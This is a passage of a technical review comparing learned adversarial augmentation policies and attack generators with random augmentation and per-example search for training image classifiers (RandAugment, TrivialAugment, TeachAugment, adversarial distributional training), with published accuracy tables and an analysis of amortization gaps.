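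*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) removes the controller from AutoAugment. For each training image, it draws $N$ operations uniformly at random from a list of 14 and applies them in order, all at the same magnitude $M$. With $N=2$ there are only $14^2=196$ possible sequences. The user chooses $N$ and $M$ by training the classifier with a handful of settings and comparing validation accuracy.

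"RandAugment: Practical Automated Data Augmentation with a Reduced Search Space" cites earlier work as evidence that learned policies help mainly by making the training examples more varied, which uniform sampling also does. Using one magnitude for all transformations also seems to lose little accuracy. Tuning the strength of rotation separately raised accuracy by about 0.2 points, and doing the same for horizontal shifts raised it by less than 0.1. The overall magnitude matters more. Larger networks and larger training sets did best with stronger distortions, so a policy that AutoAugment finds with a small network on a few thousand images is likely to be too weak for the real task. On ImageNet, the large network EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.0% with RandAugment and 84.4% with AutoAugment.

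*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) dropped the two remaining settings, leaving nothing to tune. It picks one operation and one of 31 strengths at random, then applies that operation to the image at that strength. This gives a few hundred different changes. The table shows percent accuracy, with published figures for the earlier methods. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Classifier and dataset | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | RandAugment | TrivialAugment |
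|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 97.03 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 97.46 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 82.22 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 84.33 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, SVHN core set | 97.12 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.11 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.20 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 78.07 |

TrivialAugment has a clear lead only on CIFAR-100. On SVHN it scores below RandAugment's published figure, but Müller and Hutter could not reproduce that figure and got 98.06% for RandAugment in their own code. They also tried all 90 combinations of $N$ and $M$ for RandAugment with a smaller Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. The best combination reached 96.42% after 91 training runs, while TrivialAugment reached 96.62% after one.

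None of these comparisons includes Adversarial AutoAugment, which trains on eight augmented copies of each batch. Müller and Hutter therefore rebuilt that setup for TrivialAugment and compared the results with Zhang and colleagues' published accuracies.

| Classifier and dataset, eight copies | Adversarial AutoAugment | TrivialAugment |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 98.10 ± 0.15 | 98.04 ± 0.06 |
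| Shake-Shake, CIFAR-10 | 98.15 ± 0.12 | 98.12 ± 0.12 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 84.51 ± 0.18 | 84.62 ± 0.14 |
| Shake-Shake, CIFAR-100 | 85.90 ± 0.15 | 86.02 ± 0.13 |

All four differences are within the margins of error. Going from one copy to eight raised TrivialAugment's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet by 0.58 points, so the extra copies probably explain most of Adversarial AutoAugment's lead over other methods on CIFAR. Müller and Hutter did not repeat the comparison on ImageNet, where the controller had added 1.08 points in the original ablation.

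Uniform sampling is not always the best choice. Cubuk and colleagues also tried learning the probability of each operation in RandAugment by gradient descent on held-out images. With only 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images, this raised the accuracy of Wide-ResNet-28-10 from 86.8% to 87.4%, while AutoAugment reached 87.7%. With all the training images, learning the probabilities added 0.1 points. A well-chosen policy seems to help more when data are scarce. The learned version also has to apply all 14 operations to every image, which takes too much computation for large images.

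### What happened when the attacker was perfect

If a trained controller is only as good as random sampling on CIFAR, the reason may be that the controller is a poor attacker. Blaas and colleagues tested this by replacing the policy network with an exhaustive search. At the end of each epoch, the search finds the policy in the search space that is hardest on average for the current classifier. A controller that fully maximized its reward would choose the same policy.

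On CIFAR-10, exhaustive search, which acts as a perfect attacker, lowered accuracy by 1.1 points relative to the baseline, while random policies raised it by 0.5. Exhaustive search used the top magnitudes 77% of the time, whereas Adversarial AutoAugment used them less than 30% of the time and chose operations almost uniformly. Blaas and colleagues conjecture that Adversarial AutoAugment succeeds because its controller remains so random, with a gradual shift toward harder policies that acts as a mild curriculum.

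They also tried four simple curricula, which scheduled the augmentation without an attacker, and found that random augmentation was still competitive. This fits an experiment in the appendix of *RandAugment*, which compared four ways of setting the magnitude on CIFAR-10: constant, random, steadily rising, and random below a rising limit. All four gave a validation accuracy of 97.2% or 97.3%. These results weaken the conjecture, because if a planned curriculum does no better than random augmentation, a mild accidental one is unlikely to explain any advantage of Adversarial AutoAugment. On CIFAR, the comparison with eight copies suggests that it has no such advantage.

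The harm from exhaustive search is harder to interpret because Blaas and colleagues' setting differed from the original in several ways. They allowed fewer magnitudes, presumably because nobody can search $10^{22}$ policies exhaustively. With fewer magnitudes, a random choice is more likely to be the top one, so the shares of 77% and 30% may not be fully comparable.

They also trained on at most two augmented copies of each image, compared with eight. With eight policies, one harmful policy spoils only an eighth of the images, but with one or two copies it can dominate training. They also reported each run's accuracy at its best epoch on the test set, which makes every method look better than it is and has much the same effect as early stopping. Zhang and colleagues wanted harder policies to prevent overfitting late in training, and choosing the best epoch would partly hide that benefit.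 This choice can hardly explain a gap of 1.6 points, but it could obscure the smaller differences between random augmentation and the curricula.

The search also maximized the average loss over the dataset, so its failure isn't evidence against searching on each image separately. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image even gave higher accuracy on unmodified images than training on just one.

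A result from Müller and Hutter makes excessive strength a less convincing explanation for the 1.1-point loss. When they always used the strongest setting and varied only the operation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.45%, compared with 97.46% with random strengths. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 83.54% to 82.98%. However, their method, TrivialAugment, applies only one operation to each image, and two strong operations in a row may do much more damage. The exhaustive attacker probably also lost variety by returning to a few combinations of operations.

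The ImageNet ablation, where adversarial policies beat random ones, is good evidence that a lightly trained controller can improve on uniform sampling. It can't show that getting close to the maximum helped, because the controller probably never got close. The exhaustive search shows that reaching the dataset-wide maximum can hurt on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show that a lightly trained controller adds nothing on ImageNet. Both results would make sense if accuracy rises as the attacker moves a little away from uniform sampling and falls again as it approaches the maximum. Training the same classifier against a series of attackers, from uniform to exhaustive, with eight copies throughout, could test this.

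### Why a harder transformation can hurt

A strong transformation may change what the picture shows. Yang and colleagues give the example of SVHN, where a large rotation can turn a 6 into a 9 or a 9 into a 6. If a training set contains equal numbers of real nines and upside-down sixes that look exactly like them, the best a classifier can do is give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ on both. The rotated sixes have then lowered its confidence in real nines from nearly 100% to 50% without teaching it anything useful about sixes.

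Other transformations remove the object. If a shift leaves only a blank picture and there are ten equally common classes, no classifier can average a loss below $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ without memorizing. As the classifier trains, its loss falls on difficult but readable rotations but stays the same on blank pictures. An attacker rewarded only for high loss will therefore tend to move from useful transformations to ones that remove the object.

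Random sampling is much less sensitive than a learned attacker to bad transformations in the allowed range. TrivialAugment's widest settings allow rotations of up to 135 degrees and shifts of up to 32 pixels, the full width of a CIFAR image. The strongest horizontal or vertical shift is applied to about one image in 217, so few training images are blank. An attacker with the same settings could shift every image out of the frame.

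An augmented picture that keeps its label can also do harm if it looks unlike anything in the test set. In *TeachAugment*, Suzuki (2022) trained a network to alter colours and found that it moved them outside the range of the training photographs. With these colours, Wide-ResNet-28-10 had an error of 3.0% on CIFAR-10. A penalty that kept the overall distribution of colours close to the original reduced this to 2.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has more varied colours, the same penalty raised the error from 16.5% to 16.8%.

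The point at which augmentation becomes too strong therefore depends on the dataset. On SVHN, always using the strongest setting did slightly better than using random strengths (98.16% against 98.05%). Müller and Hutter suggest that house numbers usually stay readable even when their colours change drastically.

### A teacher that must still recognize the image

Adversarial methods usually protect the label by restricting the transformations by hand. Suzuki replaces many of these restrictions with a second classifier, the teacher, which has to recognize the altered image. Let $a_\phi$ be the augmentation network, $f_w$ the classifier and $f_{\bar w}$ the teacher. The objective is

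$$\max_\phi\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(a_\phi(x)),y\big)-\ell\big(f_{\bar w}(a_\phi(x)),y\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a blank picture gives both the classifier and the teacher a loss of 2.3, while a strong rotation gives the classifier a loss of 2.0 and the teacher a loss of 0.5. An attacker that maximizes the classifier's loss would produce the blank picture. Subtracting the teacher's loss gives the blank picture a score of 0 and the rotation a score of 1.5, so the attacker would produce the rotation instead.

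The teacher's weights $\bar w$ are a running average of the classifier's weights $w$. After each step, they become $0.999\,\bar w+0.001\,w$, so the teacher reflects roughly the last thousand steps. This worked at least as well as a teacher trained beforehand. On CIFAR-100, a small Wide-ResNet had an error of 20.3% with the running average, 21.3% with a fixed teacher of the same size, and 21.6% with a larger fixed teacher.

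The choice of teacher also limits what the attacker can find. A running average of the classifier probably shares most of its weaknesses. If a rotation makes both networks fail, the reward is close to zero, even if a person would recognize the object at once. The method may therefore miss some of the most serious failures, which matters little for test accuracy but a great deal when the goal is to find the worst case.

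TeachAugment has two augmentation networks. One takes random noise and the class label and outputs a single geometric transformation that can combine rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing. The other takes the same inputs plus the colour of one pixel and outputs a change to that colour. Neither receives the whole picture, so the geometric network can't adapt to where an object is. Both are differentiable, so they can learn by gradient ascent without REINFORCE.

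Suzuki compared the objective with two others, using the same augmentation networks and training procedure. One maximized the classifier's loss, as Adversarial AutoAugment does. The other came from PointAugment, an earlier method that limits how hard the augmented images can be. The table gives the error of Wide-ResNet-28-10.

| Objective for the augmentation networks | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
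|---|---|---|
| None (standard augmentation) | 3.1 | 18.4 |
| Classifier's loss | 3.6 | 19.4 |
| Classifier's loss with a cap | 2.9 | 17.5 |
| Classifier's loss minus teacher's loss | 2.5 | 16.8 |

Maximizing the loss alone did worse than having no attacker, which agrees with what Blaas and colleagues found. But this isn't a fair test of Adversarial AutoAugment, because Suzuki did not tune the range of transformations the way Zhang and colleagues did, and the colour network can in principle turn any image into any other. The result does show how much an adversarial policy can depend on the limits set on its transformations.

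The teacher was not enough by itself. With the objective above, the error on CIFAR-100 was 18.7%, slightly worse than with standard augmentation, because the attacker's gradient is almost zero when the classifier is confident. If the correct label has probability $p$, the gradient of $-\ln p$ with respect to that label's score has size $1-p$, which is 0.01 when $p=0.99$. Suzuki instead has the attacker maximize $\ln(1-p)$, whose gradient has size $p$, or 0.99 in the same case. This lowered the error to 17.4%. Further measures, including experience replay, lowered it to 16.8%. In experience replay, the classifier also trains on images from earlier versions of the augmentation networks. Without it, the error was 17.3%.

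For image classification, learning an adversarial augmentation policy gains little over choosing transformations at random. TeachAugment, which learns its policy, has error rates of 2.5% on CIFAR-10, 16.8% on CIFAR-100 and 22.2% on ImageNet. TrivialAugment, which chooses at random, has error rates of 2.5%, 15.7% and 21.9% with the same networks, though the training setups may differ in detail. Training with TeachAugment also takes about three times as long as training with ordinary augmentation.

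It does better on tasks for which nobody designed the random rules. Suzuki compared the methods on three networks using Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which a network has to label every pixel. The scores measure how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones.

| Network | Standard | RandAugment | TrivialAugment | TeachAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-32s | 71.7 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 72.1 |
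| PSPNet | 77.7 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| DeepLabv3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

Both random rules made the first network worse. TeachAugment improved all three networks, but by at most 1.1 points more than RandAugment. Müller and Hutter likewise found that TrivialAugment needs tuning for object detection, and they recommend it without reservation only for classification. The claim that random variety is enough is therefore well supported for ordinary accuracy in image classification, but much less so elsewhere.

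### Random levels and trained generators in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train agents to cross mazes or drive around race tracks also need levels that are difficult but possible. A method called PAIRED trains a generator to build levels on which a second agent, the antagonist, scores higher than the learner. An impossible level earns no reward because both agents fail, just as a blank picture earns none with Suzuki's teacher. Prioritized Level Replay instead draws levels at random, estimates how much the agent could still learn from each, and keeps the best ones for further practice. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that PAIRED often produced simple tracks that suited the antagonist, whereas the random tracks selected by replay were harder and looked more like real racing circuits. Replay worked better when the agent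 learned only from the selected levels and new random levels were used just for scoring. Adding replay to PAIRED also improved its results on human-designed mazes and Formula 1 tracks. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) attributes part of PAIRED's difficulty to its sparse reward, which arrives only after the generator has specified a whole level. Adversarial AutoAugment's controller has much the same problem, since it receives one reward for 20 choices. But the successful alternative to PAIRED was random generation followed by selection for difficulty, so the comparison supports something closer to worst-of-$k$ than to purely random training.

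## How close trained attackers come to the worst case

Drawing more random candidates brings worst-of-$k$ closer to the worst case. A learned attacker usually proposes one transformation per image, and its amortization gap is the difference between the worst-case loss and the loss under that transformation. The gap has three possible causes, and more training can't remove all of them.

### Three parts of the gap

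An attacker that doesn't use the image can't adapt its transformation to it, however long it trains. The resulting shortfall from the worst case is the information gap. An attacker that receives the image may still be too small or too poorly trained to find the hardest transformation, which leaves a fitting gap. There may also be a staleness gap, because the weaknesses an attacker learned to exploit a few hundred steps ago may no longer exist in the current classifier.

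To write this down, let $I(x)$ be whatever the attacker receives about the image, $g_\phi$ the attacker as it is now, and $g_{\hat\phi}$ the attacker as it would be if it kept training while the classifier stood still. Let $V=\max_h \mathbb{E}_x[L(x,h(I(x)))]$ be the best that any function of $I(x)$ could achieve. The amortization gap is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_p L(x,p)\big]-V}_{\text{information}}\;+\;\underbrace{V-\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x,g_{\hat\phi})\big]}_{\text{fitting}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x,g_{\hat\phi})\big]-\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x,g_{\phi})\big]}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

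In the earlier example with two images and three angles, per-example search finds a mean loss of 3.0 and the best attacker that ignores the image finds 1.7, so the information gap is 1.3. Suppose the attacker has an entropy bonus with $\lambda=1$. It would find 1.55 when fully trained, so the fitting gap is 0.15. If it still uses an older mixture, with 35% on each extreme angle and 30% on 0 degrees, it finds only 1.25, so the staleness gap is 0.30. Updating the attacker would recover that 0.30, and removing the bonus would recover another 0.15, but only an attacker that receives the image could recover the remaining 1.3.

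For rotations and shifts, the information gap is easy to measure by computing the loss of every image under every transformation on a grid. The gap is the average of each image's maximum loss minus the highest average loss for any single transformation. Blaas and colleagues' exhaustive search finds the average of each image's maximum loss for augmentation policies. Partial information is also a familiar problem in sequence models, and *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) lists published inference networks that receive only part of the data.

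The encoders that Cremer and colleagues studied received the whole image, so none of the amortization gap came from missing information. On training images, a larger encoder reduced the gap by 17% to 47%, depending on the dataset and the family of distributions. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too little capacity widens the gap but one with too much generalizes worse, so the gap may be larger on new images than on training images.

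Cremer and colleagues also found that a model trained together with its encoder adapted to the kind of distribution the encoder could output. On MNIST, a model trained with simple Gaussians lost 1.43 nats when the best Gaussian for each image replaced the exact distribution, while a model trained with a more flexible family lost 24.60 nats under the same replacement. The encoder and model shared an objective, so each made the other's task easier. A classifier and its attacker have opposite objectives, and the classifier gets better at exactly the transformations the attacker proposes, so joint training should tend to widen the gap between the attacker's transformations and the worst case.

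### Improving a proposal with a few more steps

*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends reducing the amortization gap by refining a network's answer with a short search on each example. Cremer and colleagues describe earlier work in which this improved training on sparse, high-dimensional data. They say it helps because the network's answers are poor early in training.

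For an attacker, the extra steps use the current classifier and the individual image, so they can reduce all three parts of the gap. If the system keeps the hardest candidate it has tried, refinement never weakens the attack. Amos suggests refinement when a network alone does poorly. He expects a network alone to do best when the answer has at most hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A rotation with a shift has three, which counts in favour of transformation attackers, although a hard angle may be difficult to predict for other reasons.

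Gradient steps are a poor way to refine an angle, though. If the attacker proposes −30 degrees for image B in the example, the loss is 0.4. The maximum of 3.0 is at +30 degrees, on the other side of a dip at 0, and small uphill steps won't cross that dip. Trying both extreme angles on each image would find the maximum with two forward passes per image. An attacker that outputs a short list of different candidates could close much of the information gap without receiving the image, if a few transformations cover most images' weaknesses.

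### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer trained networks to alter images so that a fixed classifier chooses a particular wrong class. The training objective has two parts. One, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the difference between the altered image and the original. The other compares the classifier's output on the altered image with a target output that ranks the wrong class first and keeps the other classes in their original order. Some of the networks generate the whole altered image, and others generate a change to add to the original.

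On MNIST they trained one network for each of the ten digits. Across three network designs, the average success rate ranged from 61.8% to 69.1% at the largest $\beta$ and from 89.2% to 95.9% at the smallest, where the digits also lost more of their original shape. These rates can't be converted into an amortization gap because the experiments set no fixed limit on the changes and did not include a per-example search on the same images.

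The paper shows that such a network depends closely on the classifier it was trained against. One set of networks succeeded on 82.5% of images against its own classifier, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four other MNIST classifiers, all about equally accurate. The success rate was 15.7% even against the one that had the same architecture as the original and differed only in its random initial weights. This is an extreme case of staleness, because a classifier changes far less between two updates of its attacker than between two separate training runs.

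Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rate on the two classifiers left out of training, from 15.7% to 34.7% on one and from 28.9% to 64.1% on the other. An attacker trained on several recent versions of one classifier might likewise stay effective for longer. Baluja and Fischer suggested a cruder solution, training attackers on a saved copy of the classifier and replacing any that stopped working.

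They also tried giving the networks the activity of the classifier's last hidden layer. This changed the success rates by between −2.7 and +6.3 points, with no consistent direction. The activity shouldn't help an ideal attacker, because for a fixed classifier it depends only on the image, which the network already has. The loss gradient shouldn't help either if the attacker also has the label. Such inputs can still reduce the fitting gap by saving the attacker a difficult computation. During joint training they also reduce staleness, because they come from the current classifier.

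An attacker may receive the image and still make little use of it. One attacker network on ImageNet, trained to make the classifier label photographs as soccer balls, added nearly the same faint soccer ball to every photograph. Its information gap was zero by definition, but after 6,400 training steps it behaved almost like an input-independent attacker.

### A trained network against a single gradient step

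In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) tested a trained attacker and a per-example attack on the same classifiers. The per-example attack was the simplest possible one, a single step that moves every pixel by the full allowed amount in the direction of its loss gradient. The attack network had three layers of 300 units and received the image and its correct label, but no gradients. They trained a new attack network for each classifier, so none of the attackers was stale.

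The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified at the smallest budget tested on each dataset. Pixel values could change by 5% of their range on MNIST and 2.5% on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | MNIST, one step | MNIST, network | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 44.6 | 69.7 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| Retrained once on one-step attacks | 43.5 | 90.9 | 53.3 | 35.6 |
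| Retrained over 80 rounds (MNIST) or 40 (CIFAR-10) | 11.7 | 78.6 | 58.8 | 45.4 |
| Trained with a penalty on the gradient | 2.5 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 34.3 |
| Trained against the attack network | 5.8 | 1.0 | 73.1 | 23.9 |

On MNIST the network did far more damage than the single step, especially to classifiers hardened against single steps. On CIFAR-10 the single step did more damage to every classifier in the table, but the ranking on the hardened classifiers reversed at the largest budget. There the network caused 79.7% error on the classifier retrained over many rounds, compared with 33.8% for the single step.

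The trained network may have outdone per-example search on MNIST only because Hamm and Mehra ran no multi-step attack. A slightly longer search might have found the same attacks. Classifiers hardened against one gradient step often fail against twenty. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, for example, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on single-step attacks kept 79.86% accuracy against a single step but only 0.12% against 20.

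The last row is more informative because there the learned attacker is the one that fails. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained against the attack network looks almost immune to it, with an error of 23.9% under attack, compared with 22.2% for an undefended classifier on clean images. But a single gradient step raises the error to 73.1%, close to the 76.6% it causes without any defence. The attack network therefore missed failures on at least 49% of the test images, and a stronger search would presumably find more. The corresponding difference on the undefended classifier was 26 points, so the gap widened when classifier and attacker trained together, as their opposed objectives suggest it should.

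Some of this failure probably comes from the attack network's size. All its outputs pass through a layer of 300 units, far fewer than the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the network can't produce an arbitrary pattern of changes. But a larger network alone may not be enough, because Jiang and colleagues' naive attacker was convolutional and also received no gradients, and the classifier trained against it was just as vulnerable to gradient ascent.

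Hamm and Mehra also show that an old attack can stop working when the classifier is retrained, then work again after further retraining. They made one-step attack images for an undefended MNIST classifier, at twice the earlier budget, and 93.3% of them fooled it. After the classifier was retrained on such images, only 1.1% did. A fresh attack on the retrained classifier succeeded 81.6% of the time, so the classifier was still nearly as vulnerable, but to different images. After one more round of retraining, the original attack images again succeeded 90.4% of the time.

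These images were stored, and every round involved a complete retraining. Attackers in joint training usually fall behind by much less. In LAS-AT, the strategy network only chooses settings for a fresh gradient search, and updating it once every 40 classifier steps instead of every step made no clear difference to robustness. An attacker that outputs the transformation directly is probably more sensitive to delayed updates, because no fresh search corrects its output.

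### Adversarial distributional training

Dong and colleagues provide the closest comparison between learned attackers and per-example optimization. Their method, adversarial distributional training, gives each image a distribution of pixel changes instead of one worst change. The objective of the inner problem is the expected loss over pixel changes $\delta$ plus an entropy bonus $\lambda H(\pi_i)$. Ruan and colleagues later used the same form for viewpoints, with the camera position in place of $\delta$.

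In the per-example version, the system draws $\delta=\epsilon\tanh(\mu_i+\sigma_i r)$, where $r$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any colour value. The $\tanh$ keeps every draw within this limit. Each CIFAR-10 image has its own $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, each a vector of 3,072 numbers. Because $\delta$ is a smooth function of these numbers, the search can backpropagate through the random draw instead of using REINFORCE. It takes seven steps per image and averages the gradient over five draws at each step.

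That takes 35 passes through the classifier for every image, so Dong and colleagues also trained two generators to do the same job.

- The distribution generator outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for an image, and the system then draws a change as before.
- The perturbation generator receives 64 random numbers along with the image and outputs a change directly. Different random numbers give different changes, and the resulting distribution need not be Gaussian.

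The entropy of the perturbation generator's output has no formula, so another network estimates the generator's random input from the perturbation it produced. If the estimates are accurate, different random inputs must produce distinguishable perturbations. The network's accuracy gives a lower bound on the entropy.

Both generators receive the image and two loss gradients, one computed at the original image and the other after a single gradient step. Dong and colleagues added the gradients because Jiang and colleagues had found that using the image alone gave poor results.

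To test the generators as attackers, the researchers retrained them against five already trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, allowing changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The per-example version used a stronger search than in training, with 20 steps and ten draws per step. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under each attack.

| Classifier under attack | Gradient ascent, 20 steps | Per-example distribution | Distribution generator | Perturbation generator |
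|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.24 | 9.83 |
| Trained with gradient ascent | 50.03 | 49.97 | 50.46 | 50.36 |
| Trained with per-example distributions | 52.18 | 51.96 | 52.71 | 52.82 |
| Trained with the distribution generator | 51.95 | 51.62 | 52.85 | 52.72 |
| Trained with the perturbation generator | 52.28 | 51.46 | 52.76 | 52.48 |

On the four hardened classifiers, the generators came within 0.4 to 1.3 points of the per-example distribution and within one point of gradient ascent. Retraining rules out staleness, and the generators had the image and its gradients, so the remaining gap is almost entirely a fitting gap. This gap is smallest for the classifier trained with gradient ascent and largest for the two trained with generators. These differences are small, and the paper gives no error margins, but they agree with the much larger widening of the gap in Hamm and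 Mehra's results.

The generators failed to fool the undefended classifier on more than 9% of images, while both per-example searches fooled it on every image. The generators probably did worse here because adversarial training had not smoothed the classifier's loss. Dong and colleagues found that the loss around an image was much flatter for their hardened classifiers. When the loss is smooth, the two gradients that a generator receives point close to the worst change, but on an undefended classifier the best direction may change after a short distance. If so, learned attackers are least reliable at the start of adversarial training. Accuracy also understates the gap, because it counts a barely successful attack the same as one that makes the classifier assign high confidence to a wrong label.

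The next table shows how well each attack worked for training. An image counts as correct only if the classifier withstood all six attacks in the test suite. The budget was 8 brightness levels on the CIFAR datasets and 4 on SVHN.

| Attack used in training | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 7 steps | 48.26 | 24.49 | 73.38 |
| Per-example distribution | 50.56 | 27.13 | 75.55 |
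| Distribution generator | 50.04 | 26.87 | 75.00 |
| Perturbation generator | 49.81 | 26.80 | 74.13 |

The generators scored between 0.26 and 1.42 points lower than per-example distributions, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the generators' limited capacity. The order reversed when they combined the methods with TRADES at its weaker setting: the distribution generator scored 50.78% and the per-example version 49.05%.

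All three forms also beat ordinary gradient ascent. The distributions seem to be responsible, since the generators are slightly weaker attackers and so can't be finding harder changes. Dong and colleagues trained the same generator to output one change per image, following Jiang and colleagues, whose published results they had tried and failed to reproduce. The resulting classifier kept 47.14% accuracy under 100 steps of gradient ascent, compared with 49.40% for a classifier trained with gradient ascent. Replacing per-example search with a generator therefore lowered accuracy by 2.26 points for single changes, but by less than half a point for distributions, from 51.69% to 51.26% or 51.23%.

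Classifiers trained with generators were also unusually good at resisting a single gradient step. The one trained on single changes scored 65.50% against one step, 18 points more than against 100 steps, while the difference was 9 points for training with gradient ascent. The generators work from two gradients, so their attacks may resemble one or two gradient steps, and the classifier may have partly specialized in resisting those.

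The entropy bonus had a similar effect. Dong and colleagues trained the distribution generator with the bonus's weight $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and used 0.01 in the main experiments. Larger values generally gave broader distributions and more robust classifiers, until the bonus became too large and robustness fell. Any bonus moves the attacker away from the highest expected loss, so a slightly weaker but more varied attack was better for training here. Attacks drawn from a per-example distribution were more varied than those found by repeated gradient ascent from random starts, with an average distance between attacks on the same image of 1.95 compared with 1.56.

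Some of the distributional versions' advantage over gradient ascent came from a weak baseline. With early stopping and better-tuned settings, a larger classifier trained with gradient ascent scored 54.20% under a 100-step attack, while the three distributional versions scored between 54.43% and 55.01%. Their lead fell from about two points to less than one.

### The missing comparison for rotations and colours

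These measurements all concern changes to individual pixels. No published test appears to compare a learned attacker with a per-example search over rotations, shifts or colour changes, although recent work may contain one. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) searches over six parameters (two for shifts, two for scale, and one each for rotation and shear). It proposes two gradient-free methods alongside the baselines of Engstrom and colleagues, but all of these search each image separately rather than training an attacker. In *A-Fast-RCNN*, a detector trained against a frozen occlusion attacker did almost as well as one trained with the window search that the attacker had learned to imitate. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much loss either the attacker or the search found.

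The gap of about a point on hardened classifiers may not carry over to transformations. A pixel attack changes each colour value only slightly, so the gradient at the original image is a good guide to the worst change, and a generator that receives it already has much of the information it needs. The gradient with respect to an angle shows only which direction initially raises the loss. An attacker that predicts transformations has only a few numbers to predict, which may make up for some of this disadvantage.

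The experiment would be fairly simple. Running Engstrom and colleagues' grid of 775 transformations on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 7.75 million forward passes. The resulting losses would give both the maximum for each example and the single transformation that is most damaging overall. Training a learned attacker to convergence on the same classifier would then show the fitting gap, and testing that attacker on later versions of the classifier would show how quickly it becomes less effective.

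### When a generator takes less computation

Count one forward and backward pass through the classifier as one unit. Training with $K$ gradient steps takes $K$ units for the search and one for updating the classifier. Training with a generator takes $m$ units to compute the gradients it receives, $c$ units to run and update the generator itself, and one for the classifier. The last pass provides the gradients for both updates. The two methods take the same computation when

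$$K+1=m+c+1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad K=m+c.$$

Dong and colleagues' generators receive two gradients, so $m=2$. They report that training with a generator was nearly twice as fast as training with seven gradient steps, which takes eight units. The generator version therefore takes slightly more than four units, which puts $c$ slightly above 1 and the break-even point a little over three steps. If "nearly twice" meant only 1.8 times, the break-even point would be about 3.4 steps. As a check, per-example distributions should take 36 units, 4.5 times as many as gradient ascent, and Dong and colleagues report a factor of nearly five.

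Timings from Jiang and colleagues give similar results. Ten gradient steps took 1,311 seconds per epoch, or about 119 seconds per unit. Training with their gradient attacker takes about as long as training with four gradient steps, and training with their two-step attacker about as long as with six. These generators therefore take less computation than the seven or ten steps common in adversarial training, but more than a single step. Generators save much more computation for distributions, where one replaces 35 passes per image and loses little accuracy.

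A generator that attacks a finished classifier must first be trained. Baluja and Fischer claim that a trained generator attacks faster than a single gradient step as long as it is no larger than the classifier. But each of their ImageNet generators first trained on 128,000 images. If the generator takes as much computation as the classifier, and a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward one, the generator uses less computation in total than a 20-step search on each image only after attacking roughly 15,000 images. Each generator also targets only one wrong class, and, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, each further class needs another generator.

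The calculation is different for rotations and shifts because worst-of-$k$ needs only forward passes. Under the same assumption about backward passes, three random draws take one unit. A generator with $m=2$ and $c=1$ therefore takes as much computation as nine draws, and ten draws were a strong attack on Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. An attacker that outputs only an angle and a shift could be much smaller and might not need gradients, in which case it would take hardly more computation than a single draw.

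A small attacker of this kind could also supply one of the ten candidates, with the other nine drawn at random. On an image where 5% of transformations fool the classifier, a tenth random draw succeeds 5% of the time. The attacker's proposal would be worth including if it succeeded more often than that on images where the other nine draws had failed.

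## Whether trained image attackers settle on a few kinds of transformation

If a learned attacker keeps proposing the same transformation, the classifier learns to handle it and the proposal stops being useful. Researchers often call any such narrowing "collapse", but the term covers at least three problems with different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

### Three problems that look alike

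An attacker may concentrate on the true maximum, which the point-mass proof showed its reward favours. In that case, training has worked, even if the narrowing harms the classifier.

An attacker may also get stuck at a local maximum. Because it learns by small changes, it can settle on a transformation that is harder than similar ones but easier than a very different one. An attacker trained with REINFORCE is unlikely to escape because it learns only from the transformations it samples. If it chooses colour shifts 99.9% of the time and samples eight transformations per epoch, it will try something else only once or twice in 200 epochs.

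In cycling, the classifier learns to withstand the current attack but loses its resistance to an earlier one, which the attacker can then use again. For example, Hamm and Mehra's stored MNIST attacks worked, failed and then worked again as the classifier was retrained. At any one moment, a cycling attacker appears to use a narrow range of attacks, even if it uses several kinds over a whole training run.

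Training several new attackers against a frozen classifier, each from different starting weights, helps to tell these problems apart. If they all arrive at the current attacker's transformation, that transformation is probably the hardest one this type of attacker can find. If some reach a higher loss, the current attacker is stuck. To detect cycling, one can run attackers saved earlier in training and check whether any that had stopped working now succeed.

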